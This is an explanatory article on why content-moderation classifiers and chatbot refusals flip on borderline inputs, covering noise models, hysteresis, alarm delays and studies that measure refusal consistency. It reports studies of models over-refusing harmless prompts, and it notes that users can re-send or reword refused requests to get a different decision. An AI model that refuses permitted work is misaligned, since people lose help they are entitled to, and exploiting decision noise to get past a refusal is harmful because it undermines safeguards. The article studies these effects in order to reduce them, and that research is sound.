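# Unstable decisions in content moderation and AI refusals: why borderline inputs flip, and what prevents it

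## Why a decision near a threshold flips

Content moderation means checking posts, messages and images against a set of rules and removing or restricting whatever breaks them. Online platforms do much of this with software. AI companies use similar software, and also train their chatbots, to refuse requests for things like weapon instructions. These systems usually start with a matter of degree, such as how closely a message resembles a threat, and must turn it into a yes or a no. Content far from the threshold between the two tends to get the same answer every time, but content close to it may not. A chatbot may therefore refuse a request, then answer it in full when the user sends the identical words again.

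### Two kinds of system

A separate classifier is a program used only to judge content. It can screen a post before publication, a prompt before a chatbot processes it, or the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. OpenAI offers one free to outside developers. For each category of harm, such as harassment or self-harm, it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in the category. Developers can act on the flag or compare the score with a threshold they choose.

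The threshold is the score at which the system changes its action. An input's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. If a forum hides posts that score 0.50 or more, a post at 0.48 stays visible with a margin of 0.02. A false positive is acceptable content that the system flags, and a false negative is prohibited content that it misses. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse, so the best threshold depends on which error does more harm.

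Moving the threshold does not improve the classifier's scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the classifier's results by category, on a measure that covers every possible threshold and has a maximum of 1. Sexual content gets 0.950 and threatening harassment 0.637, and an operator who wants to raise the lower figure needs a better classifier.

A language model can also refuse requests by itself. Developers train it on requests it should decline until it gives replies such as "I can't help with that" to roughly the right ones. Such a model outputs no score and has no threshold set by hand, but it has something that works like both. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) computes a refusal probability for any request by adding up the probabilities that the model gives to a list of stock refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues,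 2026) found that a simple readout of a model's internal state, taken before it has written a word, predicts whether its most likely reply will be a refusal. Given one prompt that the model goes on to refuse and one that it goes on to answer, the readout ranks the refused prompt higher more than 99% of the time in all seven models tested.

Behaviour alone can also reveal an implicit threshold. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions with graded amounts of evidence for taking an action, and placed each model's threshold at the level of evidence where it answered yes half the time. They studied when models act, not when they refuse, but the distinction between sensitivity and criterion also applies to refusals. On one test of when to use a tool, two models had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely used the tool and the other used it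 on most examples.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same idea to refusals. They tested 13 models on fixed requests while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message. All 13 were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering. Their ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones changed much less, and not consistently. For a model of about average ability in their data, the shift works out to refusing 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. They tested the three frontier models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the finding rests mostly on the ten open-weight models. Still, it means an operator can move a chatbot's threshold by editing a paragraph of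 instructions, perhaps without intending to.

The idea of a single implicit score is a simplification. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in one multilingual model, the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests is almost unrelated to the internal change that produces the refusal. Such a model can detect harm equally well in two languages but refuse more often in one of them.

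### Four kinds of flip

A decision flips when it changes for a reason other than a relevant change in the content. Decisions change in four situations, and some of those changes have a good explanation.

A decision can flip even when the same input is submitted again. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word and draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance the unlikely words get, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. Even at zero, the reply can vary. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) ran each prompt five times at temperature zero and got five identical texts for 73.4% of prompts from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% from another, Qwen 2.5 7B. The texts probably varied because of tiny differences in how graphics chips round their arithmetic. Different texts can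 still express the same decision, but a changed decision is a defect because nothing in the request can account for it.

Rewording is harder to judge because changing a few words can also change the request. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guard models, which are classifiers that check a chatbot's answers. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41, on a scale where, unlike OpenAI's, higher means safer. A threshold of 0.5 therefore wrongly classifies the second refusal as unsafe. In other cases, the decision should change with the wording. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training data built from pairs of prompts on the same topic, where one asks for facts or history and the other asks for propaganda or incitement. A good system answers the first and refuses the second. Any test of rewording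 therefore has to check that the meaning stayed the same.

A decision can also flip when another model, or a new version of the old one, judges the same content. Researchers call the share of inputs on which two models disagree "churn". *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the arithmetic for a model that is right 90% of the time and a successor that is right 91% of the time. The two disagree on 1% of inputs if the successor fixes some old errors and makes no new ones, and on 19% if their errors never coincide. Some of those changes are corrections, so *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) counts only "negative flips", the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

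A new model version can also spread its scores differently, so the same threshold flags a different share of inputs. OpenAI warns developers that policies built on its moderation scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*, the developer adharbertwork complained that switching to a newer moderation model had increased flagged items from about 10 a day to about 1,000, and that raising the thresholds had not fixed the problem. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how many of the extra flags were mistakes.

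In the last situation, a monitor may rescore an answer as it grows or an account as its messages pile up. The score should change when the content does, but it becomes a problem when the score repeatedly crosses the threshold while the content barely changes. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that draft a whole answer and refine it over many passes. It scored every pass with a small classifier and counted the passes whose score fell close to the threshold. The classifier's verdict was less reliable when there were more of these passes. Engineers handle repeated crossing with hysteresis, a rule that requires a higher score to start a restriction than to keep it.

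### A model of the noise

A very simple model accounts for much of this. Suppose that every input has a true score *s*, and that on each try the system works with

observed score = true score + noise.

"True" here means the average score the system would give over many tries. It does not mean correct. If the noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation σ, and the threshold is *T*, then the probability that the system flags the input is

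*p* = P(flag) = Φ((*s* − *T*)/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Two independent tries disagree if the first flags the input and the second does not, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The total is 2*p*(1 − *p*). It can never exceed one half, and it reaches one half when the true score sits exactly on the threshold.

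Here are some invented numbers, with *T* = 0.50 and σ = 0.05:

| True score | Distance from threshold | Chance of a flag | Chance that two tries disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4σ below | 0.00003 | 0.006% |
| 0.40 | 2σ below | 0.02 | 4% |
| 0.45 | 1σ below | 0.16 | 27% |
| 0.48 | 0.4σ below | 0.34 | 45% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

At 0.48, the outcome is not far from a coin toss. At 0.30, about one pair of tries in 16,000 disagrees. Stability depends on the margin relative to the noise. If σ were 0.005 instead of 0.05, the input at 0.48 would be as steady as the one at 0.30 is now.

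The chance of seeing a flip also depends on the number of tries. An input at 0.40 gets two different decisions in only 4% of pairs of tries, but over twenty tries it has a 37% chance of getting at least one decision that differs from its usual one. A flip rate, the share of inputs that receive more than one decision across repeated tries, therefore means little without the number of tries per input.

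Moving the threshold shifts the unstable zone along the scale without changing its width. Raising *T* to 0.60 stabilizes the input at 0.48, where two tries now disagree less than 2% of the time. But at 0.58, where two tries used to disagree about 10% of the time, they now disagree 45% of the time.

Moving the threshold can still change the overall flip rate, because that rate depends on how many inputs lie in the zone. Imagine a million posts, of which 2% have true scores spread evenly between 0.40 and 0.60 and the rest score far outside that band. With *T* back at 0.50, two tries disagree on average on about 27% of the posts in the band, or roughly 5,500 posts. If the band holds 20% of the posts, the same classifier with the same noise disagrees on roughly 55,000. An operator could put the threshold where few posts score, but would have to accept the resulting false positives and false negatives.

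Models differ in how many requests fall near their refusal threshold. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) put 300 sensitive requests, each in several wordings, to a handful of models that have since been superseded. GPT-5.2 gave a mix of refusals and answers on 75 of the requests, while two Claude models did so on 32 to 38. The flip rate also depends on the test, and deliberately borderline requests will produce a far higher rate than ordinary traffic would.

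The formula fits the evidence only partly. Pinneri and Louizos found that rewording flipped under 1% of the answers that guard models had scored as confidently safe, and between 24% and 83% of those in the middle of the scale, depending on the guard model. The formula predicts this pattern. But rewording also flipped between 36% and 75% of the answers scored as confidently unsafe, which the formula does not predict if σ is the same everywhere. Round percentages in that group, such as 50, 60 and 75, suggest that it contained few answers, but the simplest reading is that rewording changes some scores much more than others.

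The noise comes from different places in the four situations. A classifier that repeats the same computation on the same text has almost no noise between tries, so it repeats any error it makes on a particular wording. Its noise appears only across wordings or versions. In a language model, most of the randomness enters after the computation, when the model samples its words, but the chance that two independent tries disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*) wherever *p* comes from. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found on factual questions that temperature changes the answer as well as the confidence attached to it, so it does not simply shift the threshold.

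A model's own uncertainty is a mediocre predictor of which decisions will flip when it is retrained. On eight chemistry datasets, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that disagreement with a second trained model predicted these flips better than the first model's uncertainty did. Moderation data may behave differently, but the result suggests that an input can seem far from one model's threshold and still change sides after retraining.

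### Stability and accuracy

A steady decision can be wrong. If a prohibited post has a true score of 0.30, the classifier in the worked example misses it almost every time, and removing all the noise would make it miss the post every time. A filter that flags everything has a flip rate of zero. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that a fully deterministic training procedure produces models that never disagree with one another, however inaccurate they are. Models that are always right must also agree, so agreement alone is no evidence of accuracy.

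Pinneri and Louizos ran into this when they tried to make their guard models more consistent. They trained each model to give all the paraphrases of an answer the same score, at first using the paraphrases' average score as the target. Before training, more than half of the answers in the middle of the scale flipped. Afterwards, about 14% did for the larger models and 3% for the smaller ones, but accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by roughly 1%. Fewer answers changed label because the training had pushed scores towards "safe", and the models tended to label everything that way. A more cautious target, which usually leaned towards the less safe scores in each set, left about 30% of the middle answers flipping but raised accuracy by between 2% and 3%.

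## How engineers prevent repeated switching

Pinneri and Louizos made their guard models more stable by retraining them. Engineers who work with noisy measurements often keep the measurement as it is and change the rule that turns it into an action. For example, if a heating thermostat turned the boiler on whenever the sensor read below 20°C and off whenever it read above, a draught or a small sensor error could switch the boiler many times an hour. The thermostat therefore has two thresholds. It might turn the boiler on at 19.5°C and off at 20.5°C, and leave it as it is in between.

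### Two thresholds and a memory

The electronic version is the Schmitt trigger, which the American scientist Otto Schmitt devised in the 1930s as a graduate student. According to the Bakken Museum's *Schmitt Trigger*, the idea came from his study of nerve impulses in squid. Schmitt published the circuit in 1938 as "A Thermionic Trigger". *Comparators and Schmitt Triggers* explains that "trigger" then meant a circuit with two stable states. Schmitt's circuit feeds part of its output back, which moves the threshold. Once the output is high, the input has to fall below a new, lower threshold to bring it down again.

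For a moderation score *s*, the same idea gives this rule:

- start restricting if *s* ≥ *T*on;
- stop restricting if *s* ≤ *T*off;
- otherwise keep the current decision.

*T*off is lower than *T*on, and the scores between them form the dead band. Here are ten invented scores for a conversation that a monitor rescores after every message. The conversation starts out allowed.

| Reading | Score | One threshold, 0.50 | Two thresholds, 0.60 and 0.40 |
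|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | allow | allow |
| 2 | 0.52 | restrict | allow |
| 3 | 0.49 | allow | allow |
| 4 | 0.53 | restrict | allow |
| 5 | 0.61 | restrict | restrict |
| 6 | 0.55 | restrict | restrict |
| 7 | 0.48 | allow | restrict |
| 8 | 0.51 | restrict | restrict |
| 9 | 0.44 | allow | restrict |
| 10 | 0.39 | allow | allow |

The single threshold switches six times, and the pair of thresholds switches twice. But the pair allows a score of 0.53 at reading 4 and restricts a score of 0.44 at reading 9, so it treats the less suspicious reading more harshly. It also acts later in both directions, starting restriction at reading 5 instead of reading 2 and making the final release at reading 10 instead of reading 9.

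The operator can choose whether to delay the start of a restriction or its end. With thresholds of 0.50 and 0.40, the system also switches only twice on this series, but it restricts the eight readings from 2 to 9. With thresholds of 0.60 and 0.50, it still switches twice and restricts only readings 5 and 6. Industrial alarms normally delay the end. In *OperAItor* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate chemical processes, a high alarm with limit *L* sounds as soon as the reading reaches *L* and clears only when the reading drops below *L* − *h*.

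The dead band prevents repeated switching only if the system stores its previous decision, because a score inside the band, such as 0.50, leaves that decision unchanged. Without the stored decision, the two thresholds divide the scale into three zones, and the operator has to choose a third action for the middle one, such as sending the case to a human reviewer. A score hovering around 0.40 or 0.60 would then flip between two of the three actions.

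Hysteresis needs only one bit of storage to record the last decision, but the system must attach that bit to a message, a conversation or an account. If the bit is attached to the conversation, a user who gets a refusal can paste the same words into a new conversation, where the system has no record of the first decision and the second is just as unpredictable. Hysteresis therefore helps when a monitor keeps rescoring the same thing, but it helps with repeated requests, rewordings or a change of model only if the system can recognize that it has seen the request before.

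### How wide to make the band

Suppose noise never moves a score by more than *e* in either direction. Every reading of an unchanged true score *s* lies between *s* − *e* and *s* + *e*, so two readings can differ by at most 2*e*. Switching on and then off requires one reading at or above *T*on and a later one at or below *T*off, which differ by at least the width of the band. If the band is wider than 2*e*, noise alone cannot produce both readings, so the decision may switch once but will not switch back until the true score changes.

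With *e* = 0.05 and thresholds of 0.60 and 0.40, the true score has to move by at least 0.10 between one switch and the next. The rule can therefore miss real changes. Content with a true score of 0.54 never produces a reading above 0.59, so if the system starts by allowing it, it will always allow it. Restriction is certain only at true scores of 0.65 or above, and release only at 0.35 or below. Between those scores, the decision depends on earlier decisions and chance. A wide band makes errors less frequent, but they can last a long time.

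Real noise seldom has a hard limit. Under a bell curve, some reading will eventually cross any band, and the useful question is how often. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, a thesis on industrial alarms, treats the alarm as a system that hops between two states. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a reading reaches the upper threshold and *p*₂ the chance that one falls to the lower threshold. If successive readings are independent, the alarm is on for a share of the time equal to

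*p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂).

It follows that the average number of switches per reading is 2*p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂). Take noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and acceptable content with a steady true score of 0.45:

| Rule | Share of time restricted | Average readings per switch |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, 0.50 | 16% | 4 |
| On at 0.60, off at 0.40 | 0.8% | 370 |
| On at 0.50, off at 0.40 | 50% | 6 |

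The last row shows the effect of adding a dead band below an existing threshold. Switching becomes somewhat rarer, but the system restricts acceptable content half the time instead of a sixth of the time, because each false alarm takes longer to clear. The symmetrical band in the second row switches less and restricts acceptable content less of the time, as long as the true score stays constant, but it responds more slowly when the score changes. If the true score jumps to 0.55, the single threshold restricts after 1.2 readings on average and the symmetrical band after about 6.

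A dead band that is narrow compared with the noise does little to prevent repeated switching. Engineers call an alarm that repeatedly sounds and clears "chattering". Naghoosi measured chattering with an index that averages the inverse of the gaps between alarms, so an alarm that repeats every second gets the maximum of 1. In a simulation with a threshold of 2, a 20% dead band lowered the index only from 0.19 to 0.16. The band was 0.4 units wide, while the noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 in one half of the data and 2 in the other.

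Naghoosi points out a flaw in the index, which can fall even when the operator has more alarms to deal with. Two alarms one second apart score 1, but adding a third alarm two seconds later lowers the score to 0.75. Anyone who tunes a system to such an index should also count the alarms.

Naghoosi also analysed two days of flow measurements from an industrial plant. The alarm sounded when the flow fell below 12 and cleared when it rose 23% above that, and it sounded 75 times in one hour. Most of these alarms came from a short stretch in which the readings had a standard deviation of 13.5, about five times the width of the dead band, and Naghoosi judged that a dead band could not remove them. Raising the threshold to 16.5 and keeping the dead band at 23% reduced the count to 47. The threshold was therefore part of the problem, and widening the dead band would have been the wrong first remedy.

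### Waiting before acting

A system can also wait before it switches. An on-delay makes an alarm sound only after the reading has stayed past the threshold for a set time, and an off-delay makes it clear only after the reading has stayed back on the safe side for a set time. The OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime*, part of a standard for industrial communication, gives the example of an electric motor, which normally draws a large current for a moment as it starts. If the large current persists, there is a fault. An on-delay separates the two cases, which a threshold on the current alone could not do.

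Debouncing works the same way but counts readings instead of time. For example, a filter that checks a chatbot's answer as it appears might wait for several flagged words in a row. With the noise from the table and a single threshold of 0.50, content with a true score of 0.45 triggers its first false alarm after about 6 readings on average. Requiring three flagged readings in a row raises that average to about 300. For content with a true score of 0.55, the same requirement increases the average wait for a correct restriction from just over one reading to about four.

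These figures assume independent noise. In practice, one high reading tends to follow another, so three in a row are weaker evidence than they would be if the noise were independent. The same assumption affected Naghoosi's estimates. The formula predicted a chattering index of 0.12 for the plant's flow alarm, but the true value was 0.09.

Industry has standard starting values for both methods. Naghoosi gives the recommendations in two alarm standards, with each delay applying to either the start or the end of an alarm:

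| Signal | Dead band | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flow rate | 5% | 15 seconds |
| Level | 5% | 60 seconds |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 seconds |

Naghoosi objects that signals of the same type can carry very different noise, so an engineer should check each signal's history before choosing a value. The ISA, the automation society behind one of the standards, says on its blog that a dead band of 1% or an off-delay of 5 seconds "dramatically reduces chattering", and that an off-delay of 60 seconds turns a cluster of alarms into one. The post gives no measurements for these claims.

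An on-delay postpones the alarm itself, which matters if the danger is real. An off-delay, or a dead band on the safe side of the limit, lets the alarm sound promptly and postpones only its clearing. According to Control Global's *How to reduce alarm chatter*, this also carries a risk, because a real problem can begin during a false alarm without producing a new signal, and the operator may not react. The article recommends fixing the cause, by repairing the instrument or correcting the threshold, before adding any delay. For a moderation system, the equivalent is to improve the classifier.

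Some of the clearest measurements of what a delay achieves come from hospital alarms. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reviews several studies. In one intensive care unit, a 14-second delay cut false alarms by 50%, and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. A study of trauma patients recorded 316,688 alarms over 12 months and calculated that a 2-second delay would have removed 25% of them and a 5-second delay 49%, so many of the alarms were evidently very short. The trauma figures count all alarms, so they don't show how many of the removed alarms would have been false.

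The review also compares adding a delay with lowering the limit on blood oxygen monitors, which sound an alarm when the level drops too low. Lowering the limit would reduce false alarms but might miss more episodes of dangerously low oxygen. Keeping the limit and waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would cut false alarms by 60%. Waiting works better here because many false alarms are brief, whereas a lower limit would also ignore mild drops that last. Waiting would not help with a classifier that keeps misreading the same fixed text.

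Mobile networks combine a margin with a delay. Halfway between two towers, the stronger signal may come from one tower at one moment and from the other at the next. If the phone always moved to the stronger one, it would switch back and forth, which engineers call the ping-pong effect. Each handover takes some work and risks an interruption, so networks commonly require the new tower to be stronger by a set margin for a set time. Setting either value too low allows the ping-pong effect again, while setting either too high keeps the phone on a fading signal and may drop the call. A phone on a fast train has less time to switch than one carried by a pedestrian.

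### A minimum time between switches

A delay timer makes the system wait before it acts, while a dwell time blocks further switching for a set period after each switch. *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (2026) analyses dwell times for machines that switch between several operating modes. During the wait, the machine may drift further from its target because it cannot switch, even when the switching rule calls for it. The paper proves that this drift stays within a limit, because the wait is short and the machine's motion follows known equations.

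Moderation has no such guarantee. If a dwell time forced a system to keep allowing a conversation for ten minutes, the user could request anything in that time. An operator would therefore normally apply the dwell time only to restrictions, so that a restriction can begin at once but must last for a minimum period. Temporary account restrictions work this way. A latch instead holds the restriction until someone resets it.

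Hysteresis can guarantee a minimum time between switches without any timer. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, study an AI agent that chooses between two ways of controlling a machine. The agent picks the first when a decision score reaches *h*, picks the second when the score falls to −*h*, and otherwise keeps its choice. If the score can change by at most *M* per second, the time between two switches is at least

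2*h* / *M*.

Between switches, the score has to cross the whole band, a distance of 2*h*, at a rate of at most *M*. If the band is 0.20 wide and the score moves by at most 0.02 per second, switches are at least ten seconds apart.

The proof requires the score to be a smooth function of a state that also changes smoothly and stays within fixed bounds. Moderation scores don't meet this condition, because they arrive one at a time and a single new message can move a score from 0.1 to 0.9. A weaker version of the result holds if the change from one reading to the next is limited. In the invented series, the largest jump is 0.08, so crossing a band of 0.20 takes at least three readings, and the two switches are five readings apart. If an operator can't limit the jumps, the band doesn't guarantee a minimum time between switches, and the operator needs a timer to guarantee one.

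A score can vary randomly without jumping. When such a score reaches a single threshold, it typically crosses it infinitely many more times in the next instant. *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) proves that using separate thresholds for switching on and off leaves only finitely many switches in any finite period. In the paper's example, a decision with thresholds at 1 and −1 switches twice on a simulated path where a decision with a single threshold switches many times. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum time between switches, because a random path can always cross the gap between the thresholds unusually fast.

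Eslami and Yu want a minimum time because switching can do damage in itself. Two controllers may each bring a machine safely to rest, while rapid alternation between them makes it unstable. Suppose that a measure of the machine's error shrinks at rate γ while one controller is in charge, and that each switch can multiply the measure by up to ν. The error dies away if the average time between switches is longer than

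ln ν / γ,

since each controller then has time to undo the harm of the last switch. The condition concerns the average, so it permits an occasional burst. In one simulated system the formula gave 1.30 seconds, and the machine actually became unstable when the average fell below about 1.2. Delays in the agent's decisions lengthen the required time, so a slower agent has to switch less often. This result carries over to moderation only where decisions change what comes next, for example if users who meet a refusal reword their request and so produce a new score.

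### A test on coding agents

*Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tests a plain threshold against a hysteresis trigger on recordings of 20 runs of a coding agent, a program that fixes software bugs by reading files, making edits and running tests on its own. Each run has between 25 and 59 actions. A monitor reads every action and keeps a score for the agent's "frustration", which rises after events such as errors and fades with time. The monitor is meant to alert a person when the agent seems stuck.

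The plain trigger fires at every action where the score is 0.7 or more. The hysteresis trigger fires when the score rises past 0.7 and cannot fire again until the score has dropped below 0.5. It also has a dwell time of five actions. Modgil replayed the runs with different intervals between actions:

| Seconds between actions | Plain threshold, median firings per run | Hysteresis trigger, median firings per run |
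|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 or 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 | 0 |

The difference in the first row comes from when each trigger alerts, not from the dead band. The plain trigger fired 18 times because it repeats its alert at every action above the threshold. The trigger with the dead band fired once because it alerts only when the score crosses the threshold, and at intervals of one second or less, the score never fell back below 0.7 after passing it. A single threshold that alerted only on upward crossings would also have fired once.

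The band and the dwell time could matter only where the score fell and rose again. In an extra test, Modgil stretched the uneven pauses of real agent runs until the score hovered near the threshold. The score then crossed the threshold more than once in 9 of the 20 runs, up to four times in a run, while the hysteresis trigger fired at most three times in any run. The test doesn't separate the effect of the band from that of the dwell time.

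More surprisingly, whether the alarm goes off depends on how fast the agent acts, even if its behaviour is otherwise identical. The monitor's score fades towards a resting level of 0.10, and the distance to that level halves every 150 seconds. Near the alarm threshold of 0.7, the score falls by about 0.003 between actions one second apart and by about 0.145 between actions a minute apart. Events add an average of 0.015 to 0.036 per action. The score therefore climbs until the alarm is permanently on if the agent is fast, but fades before reaching the threshold if the agent is slow. Modgil found that the plain trigger fired occasionally only in a narrow range of intervals in between.

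This happened by accident in Modgil's earlier work. A software fault had set the time between actions to zero, so the score never faded, and Modgil discovered this only after publishing the results. Modgil then timed five runs of a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, to find a realistic interval. The median was 1.5 seconds between actions, well inside the range where the alarm stays on. The corrected paper limits that conclusion to the setup it measured. In a companion study of larger models, the agents were slower, and the score never reached its ceiling in the shorter sessions.

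A statistic that counts observations instead of seconds avoids the problem. Modgil tried CUSUM, a standard method for detecting change, which here added 0.9 for each action with an error, subtracted 0.1 for each action without one, and fired when the total reached 1. It fired at the same 26 actions at every interval, so the agent's speed didn't affect it, but it still fired often. Designers of an account monitor also have to choose between counting time and counting messages. If the score fades by the day, a user who sends a hundred messages a day can reach a high score with the same proportion of borderline messages that would leave a weekly user's score low. If it fades by the message, a month without messages doesn't lower it.

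Modgil also checked whether the alerts came at useful moments, using the one run that people had labelled. Four alternative triggers, including the hysteresis trigger, together scored two matches out of nine with the moments when at least two of three annotators would have stepped in. The hysteresis trigger matched none, as both matches came from a trigger that fired almost constantly. One run is very little evidence, and the annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, so their labels were a weak standard for judging any of the triggers.

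## The same request asked twenty times, and reworded

Modgil's monitor carried a score from one action to the next. But a chatbot that gets a request in a new conversation usually has no record of its earlier replies, so each reply is a new draw from the same probabilities. To measure how much these draws differ, Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two public test collections to four publicly downloadable models. The models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

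Each model received each request twenty times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so a new seed normally leads to different random choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, then labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, a partial answer (limited information with caveats or warnings) or a full answer.

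Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) is the share of a request's tries that got its most common label:

SSI = tries with the most common label / all tries.

Twelve refusals, five partial answers and three full answers give an index of 12/20, or 0.60. A request that always gets the same label has an index of 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means that at least five of the twenty tries got a different label from the most common one. The flip rate is stricter, because one different label in twenty is enough to count as a flip.

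| Model | Replies that were refusals | Flip rate, all 20 tries | Flip rate, 5 tries at temperature 0 | Flip rate, 5 tries at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

On average, 24.9% of requests flipped over the twenty tries. Only 6.7% to 12.0% were unstable, depending on the model, so most requests that flipped had just one to four labels that differed from the most common one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the average flip rate over five tries from 7.8% to 19.4%. Qwen 3 refused most often and also had the highest flip rate, so stricter models were not necessarily more consistent.

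Copyright requests seem to account for much of the instability. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of the 112 about copyrighted text were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. One request for copyrighted content got two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full ones. Larsen suggests that this reflects the model's uncertainty about whether reproducing such content counts as harm.

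The exact percentages need some caution because Larsen doesn't say which model or grader they come from. The figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation also imply about 132 unstable requests, but the paper's highest total for any model is 125. This may be because some requests matched the keywords for more than one category. If the copyright figure is even roughly right, though, a test without copyright requests would find far fewer unstable ones.

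Many of the flips were also just shifts to or from a partial answer. If partial answers count as full answers, the average flip rate falls from 24.9% to 17.8%. If they count as refusals, it falls to 11.4%, which means that on about one request in nine, a model gave a full answer at least once and a partial answer or a refusal at least once. A developer may want partial answers on some topics, and switching between a refusal and a cautious summary is a smaller problem than switching between a refusal and complete instructions.

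### Graders that flip

A label can also change because the grader labels the same reply differently on different occasions. Larsen tested this on requests whose five replies at temperature 0 were identical character for character, so any difference in the labels had to come from the grader. Claude, the grader, gave mixed labels to 1 of 643 such requests for Llama and 9 of 154 for Qwen 2.5.

At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 therefore came from the grader. If the grader were as inconsistent on all 876 requests as it was on those with identical replies, it would have produced about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips, but only one or two of Llama's 45. This is a rough extrapolation, since requests with identical replies may be unusually easy or hard to grade. Still, much of the apparent difference between the two models at temperature 0 may come from the grading.

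Larsen also had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of two of the models. The graders agreed on 89.1% of the replies. When Larsen kept only the replies they agreed on, the average flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filter removes some real variation as well as grader noise, because graders tend to disagree about ambiguous replies, and an inconsistent model produces more of them.

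Some disagreement comes from different definitions of refusal. Larsen's includes replies that redirect the user towards safety. Howard and colleagues told their grader to count a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly said the model could not or would not help, so a lecture or a safer alternative alone did not count. A model that alternates between "I can't help with that" and a lecture would flip under the Howard definition but could count as perfectly stable under Larsen's.

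In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) found unstable grading in aisev, a safety-testing tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool did not set a temperature for its grader, so the provider applied its default of 1. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items failed about as often as they passed. With the temperature at 0, one or two of seven borderline items still changed verdict. Tamba adds that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer accept a temperature setting, so evaluators who use them as graders can't apply this partial fix.

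Setting the temperature to 0 helps some graders more than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), doing so cut the flip rate of GPT-4o mini from 13.3% to 2.8%, but that of GPT-4.1 mini only from 13.9% to 7.9%. Flips matter outside research because a company may use a pass or fail from such a grader to decide whether to release a model.

### Newer models and harmless requests

The models in Larsen's study are much weaker than the ones most people use, and the study used requests that a model should refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) covers newer models and milder requests. In August 2026, Jordan sent about 7,000 requests to six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most came from collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the rest were controversial.

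The models refused about 11% of the time, about 4,500 refusals in total. Jordan repeated each refused request four times in new conversations, at the provider's usual settings. In 399 cases, or about 9%, the repeats included both refusals and other replies. The number of these mixed results per model ranged from 9 to 144.

This count misses some flips. It excludes requests that a model refused at first and then answered four times, and requests that it answered the first time but would have refused later. Jordan also ignored repeats on which two graders disagreed. Even so, the count suggests that when a frontier model refuses a harmless or merely controversial request, it usually refuses it again.

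Some deployed systems are even steadier. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, asked 19 models 141 questions about protein design, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave different decisions in only 6 of 703 matched tries (0.9%).

That comparison also limits how often either version can have disagreed with itself. Suppose that one version refuses a question with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. The chance that they disagree is

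*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is the average chance that two tries with the same version give different results. The second term is never negative, so the chance that two different versions give different results can't be smaller than the first term. On these questions, the first term must therefore have been about 0.9% or less.

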